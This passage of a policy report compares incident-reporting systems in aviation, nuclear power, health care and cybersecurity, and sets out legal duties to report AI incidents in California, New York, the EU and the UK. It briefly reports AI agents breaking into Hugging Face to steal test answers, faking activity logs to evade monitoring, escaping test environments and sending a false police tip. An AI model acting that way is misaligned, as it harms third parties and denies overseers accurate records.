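NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a fairly quiet month, 8,846 arrived. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302 and air traffic controllers 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. It has issued about 8,150 alerts in total, roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports don't lead to an alert, but researchers can still use them to study a type of error.

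NASA also credits the system with a part in several broader reforms. These include crew resource management, a method of training crews to speak up and share work, which emerged around 1979, and a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. NASA also traces the beginnings of the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision to the system's reports. These are NASA's claims about its own programme, and other people worked on all of these reforms. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

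One reason is that the crash of Flight 514, which killed 92 people, led to several changes at once. According to Flight Safety Foundation, it prompted calls for confidential reporting, for equipment to warn crews of rising ground, and for changes in how controllers communicate. The FAA also moved to add an altitude warning to controllers' radar systems, and told pilots to ask whenever they were unsure what a clearance meant. If fewer airliners flew into hills afterwards, any of these changes could have been responsible, as with sea charts and lighthouses.

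In aviation, a report can prevent a crash only if it leads somebody to change a procedure, a chart or a piece of equipment. Giving equipment all the credit for safer flying would therefore overlook any reports that persuaded people to install it. The share of NASA's alerts that led to a fix would be better evidence of the reporting system's value than the national accident rate, although nobody could say how many of the repaired faults would have killed anyone.

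### More danger or more candour

The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends on both how often things go wrong and how often people report them. Suppose an airline's crews fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times in a year and report one case in ten, so the airline receives 100 reports. The next year it improves its training, the errors fall to 500, and crews trust the reporting system enough to report three in ten. The airline now receives 150 reports. It would also have received 150 if crews had still reported one in ten and the errors had risen to 1,500, so a manager who saw only the reports could not tell whether errors had fallen or risen.

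NASA warns that its report counts don't show how often errors happen. It gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft at the wrong altitude, which might be more than half of all such errors or a small fraction of them. One area may seem to have more near-collisions than another simply because pilots there know more about the reporting system.

Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows a drop from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June, with violations among them falling from six to none. The foundation suggests that operators may have been flying more safely, or that the winter weather and holiday traffic had passed, but it accepts that people may also have been reporting less, and its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

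A second count that does not depend on people's willingness to report would help. Radar recordings, for example, could show how often aircraft were at the wrong altitude, whether or not crews reported it. An AI developer could search the same proportion of its agents' logs each month, by the same method, and publish the rate of incidents it found. Otherwise, a count can rise only because staff have found more transcripts to search, as Anthropic's count of break-ins did in August 2026.

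### Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island and INPO

The nuclear industry had a pair of incidents like the two flights into Dulles. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor, describes what happened next in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stayed open, so the reactor kept losing cooling water. The operators eventually understood what was happening and stopped the leak before it damaged the reactor.

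Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there did not stop the leak for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had similar trouble passing on safety information. As with the Admiralty's surveys, people who had the information did not get it to those who needed it, though no one has shown that they were keeping it secret.

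The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, says this happened within nine months of the accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* says two weeks, which may be the date of an early decision rather than the start of operations.

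INPO belongs to the companies that run the plants. People in the industry usually say that plants report events to INPO, which circulates the lessons to the others. INPO also sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant, and it gives the results to the plant's managers but not to the public. The industry's mutual insurer expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating can cost a company money even though it isn't published.

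This arrangement addresses two weaknesses of voluntary reporting. Inspectors can find problems that a plant's staff have missed or would rather not mention, and the insurer gives managers a reason to fix them. A central body for AI would need to inspect companies to find such problems. Inspection should be practical, since only a few companies train the most advanced models.

AI companies would be harder to persuade than the power companies were. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would be working for a competitor, but in 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own area and did not compete with their neighbours. Power companies also knew that a second accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant. AI developers may be starting to see their own position similarly after the break-ins of summer 2026, but they still have much more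 to gain from a rival's embarrassment than a power company did.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says that people often call INPO's creation the main lesson of Three Mile Island, and with good reason. This is hard for outsiders to test. INPO's reviews are confidential, so the public can't count the problems they uncovered or check whether plants fixed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also set new equipment requirements and paid more attention to human performance after the accident, so better results in later years would not show how much INPO contributed, or whether the shared lessons did more good than the inspections and the insurance premiums.

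### Millions of reports in the NHS

In 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) set up the National Reporting and Learning System for England and Wales. Staff usually reported an incident to their own hospital or clinic, which sent the report on to the national system without names. By the mid-2010s the system was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year, around twelve times as many as NASA now receives. Collecting that many reports was not enough to make it one of the most successful safety systems in the world.

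About a fifth of the reports described patients' falls, a problem that every hospital already knew it had, and doctors submitted few reports. According to CSET, voluntary reporting in health care more generally missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

The number of reports was also a problem. Reading 1.5 million reports at five minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 80 people. NASA would need about six people to read its reports at the same speed. Investigating a report takes longer than reading it, because a report of a wrong dose seldom explains why two bottles looked alike or who could change the labels.

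In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) gave the best-known criticism: "we collect too much and do too little". Health services had spent 15 years building online forms, databases and ways of classifying incidents. Macrae thought these were necessary, but that people learned by investigating incidents together and then changing how they worked. He wanted health services to spend the next 15 years on investigation and improvement.

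Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting* on behalf of a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice and other primary care. They agreed that collecting more reports for the sake of it was a mistake. But they had developed a way to find lessons in existing reports, and they saw an opportunity to seek reports from particular professions or specialties. Macrae welcomed better analysis but answered that, in many places, handling so much data was still drawing attention away from making care safer.

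The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Neither wanted more reports of the same kind. They differed mainly over how much analysts could help from a distance, and each could be right about different problems. A national team may be the only one able to notice a rare drug error that happens once a year in each of 40 hospitals. But once it has 300,000 reports of falls, it will learn little from another that the nurses on the ward could not have told it.

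By the time of this debate, researchers had found little evidence that incident reporting made health care safer. Still, the national team used the reports to send safety alerts to hospitals, and some of those alerts probably prevented harm. NHS England has since replaced the old system with Learn from Patient Safety Events, which is supposed to make recording easier, especially outside hospitals, and to use newer software for analysis. This should help with the problem Williams and colleagues worked on, but it helps less with Macrae's, because people still have to investigate what the software finds and persuade busy wards to change.

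AI systems can produce reports much faster than nurses can. The first pass of Anthropic's transcript search flagged several times the number of reports the NHS received in a year, but the search found only four serious cases. A central body that accepted every report developers could generate would soon have the problem Macrae describes, on a larger scale.

### Legal protection for sharing cyber threats

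In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and measures for stopping attacks with the government or with one another. The indicators are technical details of attacks and of methods for getting past a system's defences. Companies must remove unrelated personal information before sharing.

The act addresses several of the fears that keep AI developers from sharing information. It limits companies' liability for sharing and, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), protects them from antitrust law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the public cannot obtain the material through freedom of information requests, and that a company does not lose legal privilege over a document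 by sharing it. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the act also includes safeguards on how regulators use the information.

These protections now lapse and return with Congress's budget disputes. They first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since restored them for a few months at a time. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the next expiry date. The House of Representatives has put a ten-year renewal into its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only if it also restricts government contacts with social media companies. His objection has little to do with sharing threat information, but an unrelated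 dispute could just as easily hold up renewal of a central AI body's legal protections if they had an expiry date.

In 2016 the US government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange through which computers send one another indicators of cyber threats without anyone having to write a report. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published the exchange's record in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

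| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators often did not follow the number of participants. In 2022 the number of participants fell by a tenth, while the number of indicators fell by more than nine tenths because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped. In 2024 the number of indicators rose almost tenfold after one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been at most about 2 million.

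Even the peak year may not have been a good one. In an earlier inspection, DHS OIG (2022) concluded that the agency running the exchange had made limited progress on the overall quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while the numbers were climbing. A company may get little use from a long list of suspicious internet addresses if it does not know why they are suspicious or whether they are still dangerous.

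The inspectors asked 135 participants what they thought of the exchange, and only ten replied. Those ten, all private organisations, found it useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The exchange costs an average of $1 million a month to run. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that the inspectors partly blamed the decline on the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

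IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several departments' inspectors, was more favourable and concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. Both reports can be right, because companies and agencies also share information about threats by email, in briefings and through separate programmes for industries such as energy and banking. Some organisations that left the exchange may have preferred one of these channels. The joint review also found no known harm to privacy or civil liberties, a concern that was one reason for the act's rules on personal information.

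### How much the legal protection mattered

The act was in force throughout the years in the table, yet the number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. Legal protection therefore wasn't enough to keep organisations in the exchange, much as making reporting less burdensome wasn't enough on its own in the sharing game.

The lapse in 2025 was a rough test of whether protection is necessary. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members were probably the least likely to stop, because they already had agreements and were used to working together. Congress had also restored the protections for most of that time. The lapse suggests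 that established groups can survive a short gap, but it is weak evidence of whether AI developers would start sharing incidents with no protection at all.

Daniel thinks the act's present definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Even then, the act would probably leave out many AI incidents. It might protect a company that reported how its agent had broken into someone else's computers, but it was not written to cover a false tip to the police or an agent that proposes to delete its own company's backups, because neither involves an attack on a computer system.

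CSET notes that the US government, which used to rely more on standards and voluntary measures, has also begun to require reports of cyber incidents in selected areas. Cybersecurity is therefore a weaker model of voluntary reporting than the strong 2015 protections might suggest.

### Conditions that recur, and whether AI has them

NASA's system and INPO have the best claims to have worked, though neither can show how many accidents it prevented. They are very different organisations, and there is no reason to expect one design to suit every industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares nine cases from safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that designers must make, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. Still, NASA's system and INPO shared some conditions that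 the weaker systems lacked.

Neither of them can punish the people who report to it, but each works alongside a regulator that can. A waiver of FAA penalties is valuable only because the FAA imposes penalties, and a nuclear plant that ignores INPO may next have to deal with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Until recently, AI developers have faced few rules backed by penalties, so a government has had little to waive in return for a report. They fear private lawsuits more, and limiting those would take something more like the 2015 act than the FAA's waiver.

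Contributors to the aviation and nuclear systems also get something back. A pilot who reports gains protection against a penalty, and a power company gains lessons from other plants and perhaps a lower insurance premium. In the cyber exchange, by contrast, one company supplied most of the material in 2024, and about a hundred other participants could receive it while contributing little. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange already offers AI developers some benefit in return for contributing, but only if they are members.

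Expert staff at NASA read the reports it receives, and although there are many, the staff can keep up. A central body for AI could fairly easily keep the number manageable by asking for a few hundred well-described cases rather than millions of log entries. Finding the staff might be harder, since the people best able to understand the reports can usually earn more at the companies that send them.

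De-identification is a more serious obstacle. When NASA removes the airline's name and flight number from a report, the crew could be any of thousands that use the same airports. There are so few leading AI developers that rivals could often guess who had filed a report by the kind of model or test it described. INPO is a better precedent for developers in this respect because it does not rely on anonymity among its members.

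Finally, someone must have the authority to act on a warning and be willing to use it. The FAA had that authority when TWA wrote to it in 1970, but did not use it well. Babcock & Wilcox could have sent new instructions to every plant with its reactors. In AI, each developer can change its own models and test environments, but no organisation can require all of them to fix a fault that one of them has reported. Unless that changes, a central body that receives an excellent report from one developer will have to rely on the others to act on it voluntarily.

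## Current legal duties to report AI incidents

Several governments now require AI developers to report certain incidents, but the American state laws apply mainly to deaths and injuries, so they do not cover most of the failures that made the news in 2026. The White House has demanded much wider disclosure without a statute to support it. Its officials have since discussed lighter treatment by regulators for companies that comply, but this may not address what the companies fear most.

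### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The duty to report falls on every "frontier developer", which the text of the act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

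- Someone without permission gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

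A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, which can be months after it occurs.

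Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the act sets fines only for large ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500m. A start-up that trained a big enough model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under the act if it didn't. Fines depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1m per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine.

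The reporting form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. An engineer at another company would also want the model version, the cause and the fix. Large developers must separately send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could contain useful safety findings, but the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to see them.

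Other developers learn almost nothing from incident reports. The office may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the act does not mention passing them to other companies. From 2027 the office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Firm B might learn from the summary that an incident had happened somewhere, but probably not how to prevent a similar one.

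The act also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by request. However, it does not stop the Attorney General from using a company's report as evidence against it, or a plaintiff from seeking the company's copy through discovery.

California's Office of Emergency Services can decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, even if it involved no report to the state. A developer that made this choice and failed to follow the standard would break California law. If a future national body ran a federal reporting scheme that was otherwise voluntary, this provision could therefore make it enforceable against developers that chose this route, although California might receive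 fewer reports.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, which aimed to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

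Three of the four categories clearly don't fit, because nobody was hurt and nobody has reported damage close to $1bn. The fourth is closer, because METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The agents were taking a test at the time, but the act excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

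If the exclusion does not apply, the answer depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. One could reasonably argue either way. The swarm of agents cooperated, hid its tracks and attacked a real company, which is worrying, but it was a long way from killing 50 people. Snow may not have known about the faked logs, since the researchers published their findings in late August, after he had spoken. A developer has to judge the risk in private, and it has an interest in deciding that the threshold has not been reached.

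The researchers' access also had limits that a legal duty might have prevented. OpenAI let them examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the incident or repaired the damage.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so nobody can test how the state would have applied it. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That position has some merit, since the NHS collected more reports than anyone could investigate. But SB 53's threshold is so high that it excludes the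 failures other companies could learn from before somebody dies.

Firm A's near-miss with the backup files would not qualify. The loss of the clinic's records would probably qualify only if a patient came to harm. Even then, Firm B would have to accept that its agent's mistake was a "loss of control", a term the act does not define.

California may lower the threshold for reporting. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The press release does not specify which further incidents developers would have to report. OpenAI's leaders have also called for a stronger SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for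 the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 as a first step and argues that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### How many reports California has received

No count of reports under SB 53 seems to be public yet. The state has opened an online portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially, but the page describing it, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

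A total of zero in the annual summary could mean that no incident was serious enough to report, or that developers had failed to report some. If the total were two or three, readers might guess who had filed the reports. The summary could also omit incidents that only the public had noticed, because the office must review developers' reports but need not review the public's.

### New York and Illinois

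New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking and enforcement powers.

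The two laws define a critical safety incident in much the same way, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report one, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. An encyclopaedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, adds that developers have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the department will publish annual reports from 2028. Fines can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The state's attorney general enforces the act, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that private individuals cannot sue under it. They could still sue a developer on other grounds, such as negligence.

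A 72-hour deadline should bring earlier warnings, but developers will often have to report an incident before they know its cause. The deadline also has no effect on incidents the law does not cover. If the Australian Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent breached had belonged to New York, and the act had been in force, the 72-hour rule would probably not have applied, because no one was hurt.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could matter more than any reporting deadline,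 because an auditor who reads the developer's logs, and not only its policies, might find incidents that the developer missed or chose not to report.

### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for AI systems with high-risk uses. Both concern a "serious incident", meaning one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
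- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is wider than California's, since no one has to be hurt and the damage can be well below $1bn, but it still excludes most near-misses.

The first duty applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Since August 2025 developers of these models have had to track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

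A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers that sign it promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise updates until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the five-day category, which may help explain why OpenAI, a signatory, notified the European authorities when California did not require a report.

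The second duty will apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Providers will have to report a serious incident to the national authority where the incident happened, and customers that notice one will have to tell the provider. None of the American state laws gives customers such a duty. An agent that tidies up disk space is probably not high-risk, so the clinic would have no duty under this part of the act.

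An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

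| Duty | Applies from | Report goes to | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1m, then $3m |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025 | AI Office | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15m |
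| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | National authority | 2 to 15 days | Set by member states |

National authorities in the EU must tell the Commission about serious incidents with high-risk systems, and this duty at least brings together information from many places. But none of the four requires anyone to send a developer's report, or the lesson from it, to other developers.

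### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom appears to have had no comparable law by December 2026. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation and has no statutory power to demand incident reports. Existing reporting duties come from older laws on data, medicine, finance and essential services, and they fall mostly on the organisations that use AI.

Suppose the clinic that lost its patient records is in Leeds. Under UK data protection law, losing personal data counts as a breach even if nobody stole it. The clinic would have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, if feasible, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The regulator could fine the clinic up to £8.7m or 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to report. If Firm B had been handling the records on the clinic's behalf, it would have to tell the clinic,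 but not the regulator.

Other organisations would report elsewhere:

- A large hospital might also have to report a serious disruption within 72 hours under regulations that protect essential services.
- The maker of diagnostic software would report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, usually within 15 days and sooner after a death.
- A bank has to tell the Financial Conduct Authority anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

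Each regulator would therefore see the cases in its own field and ask questions for its own purpose. The data protection regulator would want to know whether the clinic had looked after its records. It might never ask why the agent ignored a written instruction, which is what other developers need to know. No regulator would hear about Firm A's near-miss, because Firm A lost no data and interrupted no service.

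The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would improve part of the current reporting law. It would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, extend the duties to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and cover some incidents that could have had a significant effect but did not. However, the bill concerns the security of networks and information systems, so it would probably not require a report if an AI agent sent the police a false tip through an open website.

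### The White House's demand for disclosure

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report incidents. In late September 2026, the heads of several AI companies and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment, a one-page pledge. It supports outside audits and safeguards against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and unintended behaviour by models. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The pledge has no penalties or timetable, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

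Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the task force issued a statement telling all companies developing advanced AI to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalty and no way to enforce the demand.

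The legal basis is weak. Stan describes the task force as having no statutory authority, no budget and no formal place in government. A presidential task force can't create a duty for private companies by issuing a statement, and the pledge the statement relied on is not binding. Still, a company would be unwise to ignore the statement. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one, the FTC might treat that as deception. Government departments can also write reporting terms into their contracts for buying AI.

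The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the charter gives the task force 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, a period that would end around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

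Other federal arrangements are voluntary too. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends practices for handling and reporting control incidents, which it defines to include events that cause no harm, but it creates no legal duty. In July the White House announced a group through which developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). That group comes closer than the state laws to passing lessons between companies, but many AI incidents involve no software vulnerability.

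Only Congress could create a general duty. Two House bills deal with incident reporting, H.R. 9333 and Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

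### What the task force proposed in November

The administration has given mixed signals about liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield for AI companies in September. By mid-October the administration was openly using the threat of liability to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected this to cause disputes over who would pay. A month later the task force reportedly moved towards leniency.

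That report concerns a private White House meeting on 12 November, and published accounts of it differ. The fuller one comes from an official who spoke anonymously. It appeared in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (roughly, "White House calls for easing liability to encourage AI companies to report safety incidents"), published by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). According to the official, the task force told agencies that their usual standards for acting against companies over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. It urged them to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer.

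*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Reuters account that relied on an administration spokesperson. According to this summary, task force members discussed how to let operators in banking, energy and emergency services disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. They separately discussed standards for developers' own incident reports.

The difference matters because leniency is much easier to defend for a bank attacked with AI, which is a victim, than for a developer whose agent breaks into a bank, who may be at fault. The task force may have discussed leniency for both, but neither account describes a policy that any agency had adopted. A developer deciding in November whether to report an incident therefore could not have relied on either account.

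Bessent's position and the November proposal may be compatible. A company that reports an incident can face penalties from a regulator and claims for damages from the people harmed. The anonymous official described relief only from regulators, which would leave victims free to sue.

### Relief from regulators' penalties

Agencies can often decide for themselves which cases to pursue, so they could offer relief from federal penalties without waiting for Congress. The FAA's waiver for pilots who report their mistakes is a precedent.

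The present arrangement gives developers reason to be careful. Ferguson helps to lead a task force that wants immediate disclosure, and he has also opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from their test environments. A company's lawyers would hesitate to send a candid account of a failure to a group that included the official investigating the company. The investigation also covers METR, the non-profit that helped to examine OpenAI's break-in, which might make outside researchers more cautious too.

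However, the relief might be worth little. In the earlier example, reporting cost the developer $10m. If $2m of that came from the risk of federal penalties, a complete waiver would still leave $8m. Federal agencies also can't make promises for the states, and California's Attorney General is investigating the OpenAI break-in. A 12-month limit is also a problem, because an investigation can easily begin after a year. Unless a waiver permanently covered any incident reported during that year, a cautious company would assume it might lose the protection.

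Waiving penalties also risks excusing carelessness. A developer that expects forgiveness may spend less on preventing the next incident, and one that has hidden an incident for months could report it just before a journalist publishes the story. As the FAA's conditions suggest, an agency could waive penalties only for prompt reports of unintended incidents that caused no serious harm, and withdraw the waiver from a company that fails to fix the fault. That would encourage reports of the near-misses that the state laws leave out, while keeping penalties for the worst cases.

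### Relief from private lawsuits

If lawsuits are the main reason companies avoid keeping clear records of harm, as McGregor thinks, protection from them would do more to encourage reporting. It would also be much harder to grant, because most claims for damages arise under state law and Congress or the states would have to legislate. The cybersecurity law of 2015 shows that Congress can protect companies that share information, but many AI incidents would fall outside that law.

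Full immunity would leave victims to pay for the harm. Suppose the clinic spent $3m restoring its records and compensating patients. If Firm B gained immunity by reporting the incident, the clinic would have to bear that cost, although it had no control over how Firm B designed the agent. Firm B would also have less reason to lock its next customer's backup files. Immunity would also block lawsuits, which sometimes reveal facts that no regulator has asked for.

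A narrower protection would keep the report out of court but leave the clinic free to sue. Its lawyers could still demand the agent's logs, question the engineers and recover the $3m if they proved their case, but they couldn't use the analysis that Firm B had written to help other developers. In 2005 the US Congress gave a similar legal privilege to material that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, while leaving patients' ordinary medical records available to the courts.

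This compromise has weaknesses. A company might label damaging documents as part of its incident report to keep them from plaintiffs, so the law would have to distinguish the report from the facts and records behind it. Victims may also never learn that they have a claim if the only clear account of what happened is confidential. A duty to notify the people affected, which the task force demanded of Anthropic in October, would help. But the compromise still seems easier to justify than immunity, because Firm B would lose nothing in court by writing a candid report and would still have to pay for the harm its agent had caused.

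## How reports are checked, combined and distributed

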